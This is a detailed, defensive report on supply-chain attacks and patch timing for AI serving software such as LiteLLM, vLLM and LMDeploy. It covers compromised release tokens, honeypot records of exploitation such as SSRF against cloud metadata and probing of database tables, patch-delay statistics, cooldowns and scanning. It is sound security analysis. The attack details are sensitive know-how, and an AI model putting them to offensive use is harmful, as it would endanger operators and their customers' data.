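| Fixed version tags | Changes to an existing release | The attacker published a new version |

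In its first notice about the October attack, LiteLLM said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's later account casts doubt on whether the controls were independent. They acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the office-device rule too, if LiteLLM had not already relaxed it. That one token could therefore override all the approval rules. Jensen and Wang think the attacker used separate tokens to start and approve the release to attract less attention.

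Jensen and Wang draw a narrower lesson, that it is dangerous not to replace a key that may have leaked. Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route, but the platform would still have held an unrestricted owner's token, which any other flaw in the platform could have exposed. The platform needed only a token limited to proposing code changes in a few repositories.

In both attacks, a tool had more access than it needed. In March a scanner could read a publishing token, and in October an experimental agent tool held a token that could change the release process. LiteLLM fixed the first case by isolating the scanner, but its review did not prevent a similar problem in a tool outside the pipeline.

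LiteLLM also had a chance to catch the attack before publication. Jensen and Wang call switching off the release repository's restrictions the "noisier approach" because it left obvious entries in the audit log. An immediate alert to several people might have let them block the release, but LiteLLM found out only after users could download it.

During the response, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of, and began replacing every credential for its internal systems and suppliers.

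### Other AI packages

The March campaign also reached telnyx, a Python client for a communications service. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package after 3 hours 42 minutes. Reports from people PyPI already trusted triggered the quarantine automatically, but the package still stayed available longer than LiteLLM had.

According to PyPI, most of its malware arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. Attacks on established packages are harder to avoid because users already have good reason to install those packages. These attacks can also spread, since attackers who steal a developer's credentials may be able to publish malicious versions of that developer's packages.

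On 11 May 2026, the security company Aikido discovered a larger campaign of this kind, called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM, the campaign placed malicious versions of more than 170 packages on NPM and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI releases was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the client library for Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the library. The malware in mistralai ran only when a program imported the library, so installing it alone did no harm.

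## How long do vulnerabilities stay open before they are patched?

PyPI took down each malicious LiteLLM release within three hours. But an ordinary vulnerability can stay in a library for years before anyone notices it, and operators may then take weeks to install the fix. Published figures for patch delay range from days to years, partly because they measure the time between different points in a vulnerability's life.

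### Five dates in the life of a flaw

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) distinguishes between when a vulnerability is introduced, discovered, fixed and disclosed. The installation date also matters, because a system stays vulnerable until its operator runs the fixed version.

- Introduction is the release of the first version that contains the flaw.
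- Discovery is when somebody first recognises the flaw.
- Disclosure is when the public can read about it, usually in an advisory.
- The upstream fix is the library's first release without the flaw.
- Installation is when an operator starts running that release.

Suppose the maintainers of a serving library release a faulty version on 1 March 2021. A researcher finds the flaw on 10 September 2025, an advisory appears on 1 November, the maintainers release a fix on 26 November, and an operator installs it on 7 December. The table gives the number of days between each pair of dates.

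| From | To discovery | To disclosure | To upstream fix | To installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1,654 | 1,706 | 1,731 | 1,742 |
| Discovery | | 52 | 77 | 88 |
| Disclosure | | | 25 | 36 |
| Upstream fix | | | | 11 |

The maintainers could truthfully report a patch time of 25 or 77 days, and the operator could report 11. But if the operator had used the library from the start, its customers' data was at risk for 1,742 days, almost five years. The 36 days between disclosure and installation are probably the most dangerous, because attackers can read about the flaw before the server is patched.

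The measured delay can depend on which date counts as disclosure. In redis-py, a developer described the fault publicly on 10 December 2022, and the fix for single commands came out 109 days later. That was three days after the CVE records of 26 March 2023. The partial fix for batches came out before either record, so its delay is negative when measured from them.

The date of disclosure can also be unclear. A contributor publicly proposed a fix for vLLM's row-number flaw, CVE-2026-73558, on 17 May 2026, but the CVE record did not appear until 13 August. Anyone who followed vLLM's code could therefore learn about the flaw 88 days before an operator who relied on CVE records.

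Version constraints can also make an operator look slow to patch. If the operator has to wait for a vLLM release that permits the patched PyTorch, a delay measured from PyTorch's release date includes that wait.

### Counting the flaws that are still open

Studies of patch delays usually end while some systems are still unpatched. Leaving those systems out makes the delays look too short, because the slowest cases are the least likely to have finished. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates the share of cases still open after time t:

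S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_i / n_i), multiplied over all times t_i ≤ t,

where d_i is the number of cases that close at time t_i, and n_i is the number still open and under observation just before then.

Suppose a researcher follows ten servers that need the same update. Three install it on day 5. On day 8, a company stops sharing data about one server, which is still unpatched. Two more servers install the update on day 20, and the remaining four are still unpatched when the study ends on day 60. Then

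S(5) = 1 − 3/10 = 0.70

S(20) = 0.70 × (1 − 2/6) ≈ 0.47.

The server that dropped out counts among the ten on day 5 but not among the six on day 20. The median delay is 20 days, the first day when S(t) is 0.5 or less. A researcher who kept only the five finished cases would get a median of 5 days and wrongly conclude that no server took longer than 20 days.

The method assumes that cases that drop out would have followed the same pattern as those that stay. That assumption fails if, for example, companies stop sharing data because they have stopped maintaining their servers.

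### Vulnerabilities in 52 model repositories

Liu and colleagues used this method to study the code repositories of 52 open-source language models on GitHub. They listed the 482 packages that the code imports and found 890 vulnerabilities for them in a database run by Snyk. They took release dates from Libraries.io, a catalogue of open-source packages.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from introduction to disclosure | 56.2 months |
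| Fixed before disclosure | 68.9% |
| Fixed after disclosure | 28% |
| Median time from disclosure to fix, for those fixed afterwards | 25 days (15 for critical flaws) |
| Never fixed | 3.1% |
| Median time from fixed release to update in a model's repository | 11 days |

For most of the 56.2 months, the public did not know about the flaw, so no operator could have patched it sooner. When an advisory appeared, a fix was usually already available. The unfixed flaws tended to be in less popular packages, with a median of 13,079 GitHub stars, compared with 63,144 for packages whose flaws had fixes.

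The team also checked which versions the models' own configuration files allowed. Of 33 models with such a file, 25 (75.8 per cent) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. StarCoder's file, for instance, allowed only Transformers 4.28.1, a vulnerable version. Across all files, 19.8 per cent of exact version requirements and 28.5 per cent of looser ones allowed a vulnerable version.

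The figure for looser requirements has the same weakness as the "potential exposure" that Mahon and colleagues measured on PyPI, because a fresh installation may pick a safe version. The study's abstract also says that 75.8 per cent "of LLMs" include vulnerable dependencies, but that is 25 of the 33 models that had a configuration file to check. The 25 models are 48 per cent of all 52 in the study.

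To see how maintainers responded, Liu and colleagues searched the repositories by keyword for merged changes that mentioned security. They found 914, and two of the researchers read them and kept 100 that fixed a real vulnerability. Of these, 79 updated a dependency. Half of the updates came within 11 days of the dependency's fixed release, but the slowest took 502 days.

All 100 changes came from 9 of the 52 projects. The 11-day median covers only completed updates, so it leaves out the projects that never updated, a problem that survival estimates are meant to solve. Including those projects would probably raise the median a great deal, but the published figures don't show by how much.

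### Does the 56-month figure apply to AI services?

The machine-learning library TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server-management tool Ansible account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities behind the headline figure, or 71 per cent. None of the three is a usual component of the serving stack described in the first section. The other 258 vulnerabilities are in about 50 packages, and Liu and colleagues don't give a separate median for them.

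The 25-day median may depend even more on TensorFlow. The study's percentages imply that about 249 vulnerabilities were fixed after disclosure, about 115 of them low-severity. A single TensorFlow release, 2.1.4, fixed 117 low-severity vulnerabilities. If these are largely the same ones, that release accounts for almost half of the delays used to calculate the median.

The introduction dates are uncertain too. Liu and colleagues use the release date of the earliest version the database lists as affected. But databases sometimes list every old version because nobody has worked out when the flaw first appeared, as OSV did with CVE-2026-73558. Such entries make the delay look longer than it was.

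A different problem makes the delay look shorter. All 890 vulnerabilities came from a database that includes only those already made public. Flaws that nobody has found yet may have the longest delays, and the Kaplan–Meier method can't include them.

Liu and colleagues contrast their figure with a median of 39 months from an earlier study by Alfadel, Costa and Shihab (2023), which covered 1,396 vulnerability reports in 698 Python packages. Liu and colleagues suggest that the packages used by language models get less scrutiny. That is hard to believe of TensorFlow and Django, which are among the best-known Python projects. They also describe the 39 months as time to discovery, while their own figure measures time to disclosure, so the two figures may measure slightly different things.

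The larger difficulty is that production services may be patched at different times from a model's public repository. The repository's maintainers may have published the code alongside the model and had little reason to update it afterwards. A company that runs the model usually has its own list of packages and may upgrade them much sooner or much later. Even when maintainers change the repository's configuration file, someone still has to rebuild and restart each server before the fix takes effect.

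PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version, which suggests that many new installations get a fix as soon as it is released. But the estimate doesn't cover servers that are already running. Measuring the delay there would require operators' deployment records or repeated scans of the version numbers on public servers. The 11-day median is best read as the pace of a project that pays attention to security.

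### How soon attacks begin

In the best-documented cases of 2026, attackers needed less than two days to exploit a vulnerability. The evidence comes mainly from honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on LMDeploy, an inference engine for text and image models. When a request included the address of an image, LMDeploy fetched the image without checking where the address led, so an attacker could make the server contact other systems on its private network. Sysdig set up a vulnerable LMDeploy server shortly after the advisory was published, and the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication.

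The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, first trying to get the server's cloud credentials from Amazon's internal metadata service. Later requests checked for a Redis store and a MySQL database on the same machine, both of which can hold customers' data. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory listed the faulty file, the parameter and the missing check.

The first attack on the LiteLLM key-check flaw took a little longer. Clark dates it to 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory entered GitHub's global database. The attacker first used lower-case names for LiteLLM's database tables, which returned nothing, and then switched to the correct capitalization. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public code or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys.

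Langflow is a tool for building AI agents. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that attackers first stole data after nearly 25 hours. Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses in the first 48 hours, but four of them sent identical code and probably belonged to one operator.

| Software | First recorded attack | Time since global advisory or disclosure | Time since the project's own advisory |
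|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy | 22 April 2026 | 12 h 31 min | 84 h 26 min |
| Langflow | 18 March 2026 | About 20 h | Not given |
| LiteLLM | 26 April 2026 | 36 h 7 min | 127 h 10 min |

The last two columns differ because LMDeploy and LiteLLM published advisories on their own GitHub pages a few days before GitHub added them to its global database. Sysdig counts from the global database listing because advisories on individual projects' pages are hard to search. Automatic alerts draw on the global database, so Sysdig's count fairly measures how much warning most operators had. It is less reliable for judging the attackers' speed, because an attacker watching LiteLLM's own page had more than five days to prepare.

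The LMDeploy figure could also be too long, because Sysdig set up its decoy only after the advisory appeared in the global database and so could not have recorded an earlier attack. An attempt on a decoy also doesn't show how many real servers attackers broke into.

Sysdig sells tools that detect such attacks, and three striking cases are not a random sample. Many of the flaws in earlier sections have no known attacks. But other companies have also seen attackers target the same kind of software. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes credential theft and cryptocurrency mining in attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports similar activity on Wiz's honeypots.

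Some attackers look for exposed servers before an advisory comes out. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, put 14 decoys online that looked like badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers (Ollama is another program for running models). The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, though roughly three quarters of the requests were only for information such as model lists and version numbers. The experiment measures how quickly strangers find an open server, not how quickly they exploit a new flaw, but someone who already has a list of servers and their versions can start as soon as an advisory comes out.

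An operator who took 11 days to patch, the median reported by Liu and colleagues, would have been late in all three of Sysdig's cases. Operators can protect a server in other ways while they test the new release, or wait in case it is malicious. Sysdig suggested that operators who couldn't upgrade LMDeploy put a proxy in front of it to remove image addresses, or switch off image models. For LiteLLM, Clark suggested a proxy that rejects keys containing quotation marks or database commands.

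### Official deadlines

CISA has set deadlines for US federal agencies that depend on the risk of each flaw. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, has agencies ask four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

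CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency has to work out only the first for itself.

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists the possible deadlines as 3 days, 14 days, 60 days, or the system's next scheduled major upgrade. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the three-day limit covers flaws in internet-facing systems that attackers are already exploiting, can exploit automatically, and can use to gain at least partial control. If attackers could gain total control, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Clark similarly told LiteLLM operators to assume that any vulnerable gateway open to the internet had been compromised.

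Agencies can meet the three-day deadline by fixing the software, disabling it or taking it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). They may need the last two options, because the LiteLLM attacker took half that time and the LMDeploy attacker just over a sixth of it. CISA (2026) warned that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between the release of a fix and exploitation of the vulnerability.

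The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that they bind civilian agencies but not their contractors, though CISA told agencies to review their contracts. Many cloud companies will face similar rules because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date. Private companies with no federal customers have no obligation to comply, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director encouraging them to adopt similar policies.

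The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for these duties. They apply to companies that make products and set no deadline for companies that only run the software to install a fix.

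Deadlines that depend on CISA's catalogue can start late. CISA added the LiteLLM flaw on 8 May, 12 days after the first recorded attack. An agency with three days to patch from that date could have met its deadline 15 days after that attack. When Sysdig published its reports on the LMDeploy and Langflow attacks, CISA had not yet listed either flaw.

The three-day rule is also little help with leaks that happen without an attacker. The redis-py fault and vLLM's row-number flaw don't fit Cybersecurity Dive's description of a three-day flaw, because they can cause harm without anyone exploiting them. An operator with many tenants therefore has reason to fix such a flaw sooner than its official deadline requires.

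## Should an operator install a new release at once or wait?

Version 1.83.0 was LiteLLM's first release after the March attack, so a cautious operator had good reason to wait a few days before installing it. But according to LiteLLM's *Security hardening April 2026* (2026), it fixed a critical flaw, CVE-2026-35030, which let attackers bypass the login on gateways that used the optional enable_jwt_auth setting. Operators using that setting had to choose between risking another malicious release and leaving a known flaw unpatched.

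It is usually better to wait a few days before installing a routine release, because malicious versions of popular packages tend to be removed from the registry within hours. But waiting is usually a mistake when the release fixes a serious flaw that attackers can reach.

### Cooldowns in pip and uv

A cooldown is a rule that makes an installer ignore releases younger than a set age. Suppose version 1.4 of a library is ten days old and version 1.5 is two days old. With a seven-day cooldown, the installer picks 1.4 today and won't consider 1.5 for another five days. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) traces the current interest in cooldowns to an argument William Woodruff made in November 2025.

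The table draws on pip's *User Guide* and on documentation from Astral, the company that makes uv, another Python installer.

| | pip (26.1 or later) | uv |
|---|---|---|
| Setting for seven days | uploaded-prior-to = P7D | exclude-newer = "1 week" |
| File with no upload time | Installation stops with an error | uv treats the file as unavailable |
| Making an exception | P0D on the command line | exclude-newer-package, for a named package |
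| Not covered | Local files and code from Git | Code from Git |

uv checks when each file reached the registry, not when the version first came out, so a file that an attacker adds to an old release still has to wait. Its error messages don't mention files that the cooldown has excluded. An operator who asks for a security fix released that morning may therefore get an error that suggests the version doesn't exist.

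PyPI suggests waiting three days before installing a new release, but many projects wait longer. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 early adopters of a cooldown, or delay, among 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3 per cent used seven days.

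The evidence for a short wait, or cooldown, comes mostly from past attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. But incidents are widely reported only after somebody notices them, so the review can't show how many malicious releases go unnoticed for longer than three days. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor. It also lists compromised build systems as a weakness of cooldowns, although a cooldown would have worked against the October attack on LiteLLM, which came through a compromised build system. A cooldown's effectiveness depends on how quickly somebody notices the malicious code.

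Cooldowns also have a free-rider problem. The user who discovered the March malware had installed it himself. If everyone had waited a week, nobody would have found it that way until the week was over. Cooldowns therefore depend on people who examine new releases right away. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan uploads, but their scans are probably better at catching crude malware than code that looks harmless.

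Nearly every release that a cooldown holds back in everyday use is harmless. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a company proxy that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All the ones Jurković looked at were normal releases.

### Exemptions for security updates

Dependabot and Renovate check a project's dependencies for updates and propose them to its developers for approval. In July 2026, Dependabot started waiting three days by default before proposing routine updates, but it still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* describes the same exemption for security updates.

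Pip and uv have no such exemption, so someone has to make an exception by hand. Shigeoka (2025), in *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, describes how a 24-hour cooldown in pnpm, a JavaScript installer, blocked an urgent fix until the team exempted the package. A project that uses Renovate together with an installer's own cooldown can have the same problem, because the installer may block a security fix that Renovate has just proposed. Renovate recommends this combination because it doesn't control transitive dependencies itself.

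The exemption also works only after an advisory appears. If maintainers release a fix quietly and publish the advisory a month later, the tools treat the fix as a routine release for that month. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) shows how much this may matter in Maven, the main registry for Java, by measuring how long dependent projects took to adopt fixed releases.

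| Dependabot feature in use | Median delay | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Routine version updates | 10.4 days | 31.0% |
| Security updates | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| No sign of Dependabot | 110.6 days | Not given |

Projects that set up routine updates may be better maintained, so the feature may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures are a reason not to turn off routine updates and rely on security updates alone. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* notes that security updates also have to be switched on, along with GitHub's dependency graph and alerts.

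Renovate's cooldown has two further gaps that affect the LiteLLM cases. GitHub's container registry, where LiteLLM published the official image of 1.83.0, doesn't give Renovate a release time, so by default Renovate holds back updates to such images indefinitely. When somebody moves an existing GitHub tag to new code, as the attackers did with Trivy's tags in March, Renovate may use the age of the original release, so the new code can pass the check at once.

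An old installer can also ignore the setting, as an outdated copy of pnpm did in an attack on the build tool Nx (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*). Recent versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they don't recognise a setting.

### Comparing the expected losses

An operator can compare the two choices by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its cost. Waiting w days is better if

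r_m p_m C_m + r_b p_b C_b > a(w) C_a.

The left side is the loss that waiting avoids. p_m is the probability that the release is malicious, C_m is the loss from installing it, and r_m is the chance that somebody exposes it during the wait. The terms with b are the same quantities for a release that is broken but not malicious. On the right side, a(w) is the added probability of a break-in during the wait through a flaw the release would have fixed, and C_a is the loss from that break-in.

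The following numbers are invented. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious and would cost the operator $5 million if installed, and 2 per cent of releases are broken and would cost $20,000 each. Waiting seven days would reveal 90 per cent of the malicious releases and half of the broken ones. A break-in through an unpatched flaw would cost $2 million. The chance of one during that week is 0.01 per cent if the release fixes no known flaw, and 20 per cent if it fixes one that attackers are already exploiting.

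| | Routine release | Fix for a flaw under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious release avoided | 0.9 × 0.0001 × $5,000,000 = $450 | $450 |
| Broken release avoided | 0.5 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $200 | $200 |
| Total saved by waiting | $650 | $650 |
| Expected cost of a break-in | 0.0001 × $2,000,000 = $200 | 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000 |
| Better choice | Wait | Install at once |

The second result holds unless the operator thinks the release has at least about a 9 per cent chance of being malicious, which is high even for a project that has just suffered an attack. The first result is less robust, since it reverses once the chance of a break-in during the week exceeds about 1 in 3,000.

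In cases like LiteLLM, where PyPI removed the malicious versions within three hours, most of the benefit of waiting comes on the first day, while the risk from an unpatched flaw grows every day. When a release fixes a flaw with no known attacks, a one-day wait may be a reasonable compromise if the server isn't open to the internet. For an exposed server, even a day may be too long, because the first recorded attack on LMDeploy came less than 13 hours after the advisory.

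### Why machine-learning stacks are slow to upgrade

An operator who decides to upgrade at once may still need days, because the packages in a serving stack depend on particular versions of one another. vLLM 0.21.0 requires PyTorch 2.11.0 exactly, and uv will not install packages whose requirements conflict. An operator can override a requirement in uv, but the combination may then fail because much of the stack is compiled code. Astral gives the example of flash-attn, a library of fast GPU routines, which can be built from source only after PyTorch is installed. PyTorch itself comes in separate builds for different CUDA releases, which is why the research cluster in the first section keeps three images. A fix in PyTorch can therefore require a new engine, newly compiled extensions and sometimes a new GPU driver.

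An upgrade can also change the model's answers without introducing a bug. A new engine version may use GPU routines that round numbers differently (rounding differences may also explain CVE-2026-7141). The new answers may then be worded differently but be just as good, so the operator has to compare the quality of many answers, which takes longer than checking for identical text.

Then the operator has to replace the running servers. Images with PyTorch and the CUDA libraries often take up many gigabytes, and each server must also load the model. To avoid cutting off customers' answers, the operator first drains each busy server, which means sending it no new requests and waiting for the current ones to finish. If a company has 20 servers, can spare only one at a time and needs 15 minutes for each, the upgrade takes five hours. Separating tenants by hardware adds to the work. Under Arceo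 and Narsing's formula, ten tenants that each have three models need 30 deployments in total if they share nothing, and all 30 need the upgrade.

Many teams put off upgrades. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on software in general, found that developers' main strategy is to avoid updates deliberately. They have some reason to wait. For example, LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* release notes list two new defaults that tighten security but can break existing set-ups: a stricter password rule and the removal of some connections unless an administrator allows them.

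### FutureSearch's billing failure

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes how the company's billing stopped working even though it was cautious about LiteLLM upgrades. FutureSearch sells AI research agents and sends its model calls through LiteLLM with tags that identify the customer's account and task. After each task, a billing program adds up the cost of the calls with that task's tag and deducts the total from the customer's balance.

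On 4 June 2026, FutureSearch upgraded from LiteLLM 1.80.5.rc.2 to 1.83.14-stable.patch.3 to get an unrelated fix. Since version 1.83.10, LiteLLM had removed tags from incoming requests unless an administrator allowed them, a security measure to prevent callers from using false tags to charge another team. Model calls still worked and FutureSearch's tests passed, but its billing program could no longer find any costs. The company charged its customers almost nothing for six and a half days. In the last 24 hours before it found the fault, it handled 74,636 requests without tags, which cost it $1,507.95.

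LiteLLM's developers had removed this behaviour from the main version of the code on 12 May, more than three weeks before the upgrade, but not from the older 1.83 series, which FutureSearch had chosen out of habit. Its engineers usually stayed a release or two behind, partly because LiteLLM's behaviour had changed unexpectedly before and partly because of the malicious release in March. FutureSearch fixed the problem by moving to 1.86.4.

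The habit may also have helped the company. It went straight from 1.80.5 to 1.83.14, skipping the malicious March versions and every version with the key-check flaw that attackers exploited in April. That was partly luck, since an old version can also contain a flaw that newer ones have fixed.

Waiting for others to find faults in a release helps only if the operator reads what they found. Version 1.83.10 had been out for five weeks, and its release notes listed the change behind the billing problem under "Breaking changes", but FutureSearch's staff missed the entry.

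### Staged upgrades, backports and temporary protection

A staged rollout exposes a few requests to a new release before the rest. For a serving stack, the operator can proceed as follows:

1. Read the release notes for every version between the old and the new one.
2. Update the lock file, build a new image and start it in an isolated environment without real credentials. Malware like LiteLLM's steals keys as soon as Python starts, so a test server with production keys is no safer than a production server.
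3. Send the same recorded requests to both versions, then compare the quality of the answers, the speed, and the records the system keeps for billing.
4. Move the company's own staff to the new version, followed by a small share of customers. Staff go first because a fault that mixes up tenants' data should not reach customers.
5. Watch for totals that fall as well as totals that rise. All of FutureSearch's cost alerts had looked for excessive spending. A new one now fires when an hour of tagged spending comes to less than $5.
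6. Drain and replace the remaining servers, and keep the old image in case the new one fails. Going back to it also brings back any flaw that the upgrade fixed.

The operator can do all this in a few hours for an urgent fix, mainly by testing less in steps 3 to 5.

A backport makes an urgent upgrade smaller by applying a fix to an older series of releases, so users don't have to accept everything else that has changed since. After the Host-header flaw, LiteLLM added follow-up protection to four series, in versions 1.83.10-stable.patch.3, 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2. An operator on 1.85 could therefore install 1.85.2 and stay in the same series. But maintainers choose which fixes to backport, and FutureSearch's missing backport shows that an old series can keep a bug long after the main version is fixed.

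The operator can also protect a server before the new version is ready by working out what an attack needs and blocking it in front of the server. An attack on the Host-header flaw needs a false site name in the request, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* notes that a proxy that accepts only the service's own names stops it. The operator should then test the rule by sending a harmless request with a false name, and search older logs for attacks attempted before the rule was in place. Such a rule makes waiting safer but may not justify a long delay. In the example above, a rule that stopped 99 per cent of attacks would reduce the expected cost of a week's wait from $400,000 to $4,000, still more than the $650 saved by waiting.

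### Patch the Planet

Operators are likely to face these decisions more often, because AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster than people can fix them. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, in which engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers check every finding before they report it, and the projects' maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. The check matters because the models produce many false alarms and, without guidance, rate almost everything as critical.

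Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) covers the first week of Patch the Planet. The engineers worked on 19 projects and submitted 64 sets of changes, and the maintainers had already accepted 37 of them. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python web library, fixed eight reported issues within hours, but a later, undated count by Trail of Bits shows that most issues take longer.

| Status | Number | Share of issues |
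|---|---|---|
| Issues found in 72 codebases | 2,055 | 100% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, awaiting acceptance | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |

Not all of these are dangerous flaws. The changes accepted in the first week also included new tests and other improvements. But the backlog supports Trail of Bits' view that finding bugs has become the easy part. Even an accepted patch doesn't protect operators until they install a release that contains it.

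LiteLLM also took part in the programme. It planned to publish the resulting fixes over three to four weeks after the engagement ended, most of them with public advisories. Fixes for the most severe flaws would go to a private registry first.

### LiteLLM's private fixes

LiteLLM introduced the registry after the October attack. It argues that an AI agent can use a public patch to work out how to exploit the flaw before most users have time to upgrade. For the most severe vulnerabilities, it therefore gives the fix first to organisations that use the registry and publishes the patch and advisory later. It says all security fixes will still become public eventually.

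Recent events support the concern about speed. The LMDeploy attacker needed only an advisory, and a patch reveals more because it shows which lines changed. There is also good evidence that AI can learn from published flaws. In one day, Trail of Bits built a system that takes old CVEs, identifies the underlying mistake and searches other code for the same one. It found new flaws with few false alarms.

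The main objection to the registry is that it protects users unequally. Operators outside it remain vulnerable while a working fix exists, and they don't know there is anything to fix. They can't add a proxy rule or search their logs for attacks, and their vulnerability scanners have no advisory to match. If only paying customers can join the registry, the people left unprotected are users of the free version, who may also have the fewest staff to deal with an attack once the details are public.

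Secrecy is also less useful if attackers can find the flaw themselves. LiteLLM's code is public, and the AI tools that help attackers exploit flaws revealed by patches also make it easier to find flaws without a patch. The fix may also leak, because anyone who receives both the old and new versions can compare them. A registry's many customers could easily include an attacker, or an organization whose systems an attacker has already entered.

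Private releases are also harder to verify. In October, comparing LiteLLM's package with its public source revealed the malicious files. Outsiders can't make that comparison while a fix's source is secret, so registry users have to trust the company's release process, which has recently failed twice.

The strength of these objections depends mainly on the length of the delay. Before publication, the delay harms users outside the registry only if someone else discovers the flaw. After publication, they face the same race to patch as they did before the registry existed. A delay of a few days therefore adds little risk for them and may spare registry users a break-in. A delay of several weeks is much harder to defend, because someone else is more likely to discover the flaw while users outside the registry have no way to protect themselves.

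## What does a vulnerability scanner find in a machine-learning stack, and what does it miss?

Most operators learn about new advisories from a vulnerability scanner, a tool that lists a system's components and compares their versions with known advisories. Scanners work well for published flaws in ordinary Python packages. They often miss compiled code inside those packages, they can't find flaws that have no advisory yet, and many of their alarms concern code the service never runs.

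### Scanning vLLM 0.21.0

Suppose an operator scans a container running vLLM 0.21.0 in September 2026, about a month after the CVE record for vLLM's row-number flaw (CVE-2026-73558) appeared.

The scanner first lists the components. A lock file lists the Python packages the operator meant to install. The site-packages folder shows what pip actually installed, because each package leaves a .dist-info folder there with its name and version. The container image also holds operating-system packages, which are recorded in a separate database. The scanner has to combine the image's layers, which add, change or delete files, to work out what the running container will contain. The GPU driver and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit run on the host machine, so a scan of the image can't check them.

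Next, the scanner gives each component a standard identifier. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main kinds. A package URL, or purl, combines the registry, name and version (here, pkg:pypi/vllm@0.21.0), so a tool can generate it automatically. The older Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) consists mainly of a vendor, a product and a version. People choose the official vendor and product names by hand, so a correct CPE is harder to generate, but CPEs also cover hardware and software that no package manager distributes.

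The scanner then looks for matching records in databases such as OSV, GitHub's advisory database and NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The affected range for CVE-2026-73558 starts at version 0 and stops just before 0.27.0. Since

0 ≤ 0.21.0 < 0.27.0,

the installed version is vulnerable. The scanner has to compare the parts of a version as numbers. In alphabetical order, 0.9.0 comes after 0.27.0 and would look safe.

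Even this simple match can fail. OSV's record for the CVE identifies vLLM by its GitHub repository, not its PyPI name. Its list of affected versions also omits 0.21.0 and many other stable releases, although the record's version range includes them. This is probably because the list follows the main branch, while vLLM prepares stable releases on side branches. A scanner that searches by PyPI name or checks only the list will miss the flaw unless it finds another record of it.

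Finally, the scanner sorts its findings by severity and reports the version that fixes each one, in this case 0.27.0. GitHub, which issued the CVE, rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10, or medium.

### Why a cross-user leak scored only 5.3

Many teams patch flaws rated "high" (7.0 or more) quickly and leave the rest for routine upgrades. That rule would pass over CVE-2026-73558, even though the flaw can give one customer another customer's answer. The score comes from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which adds a number for the harm to a number for the ease of attack:

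Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.62

Score = 3.60 + 1.62 = 5.22, rounded up to 5.3.

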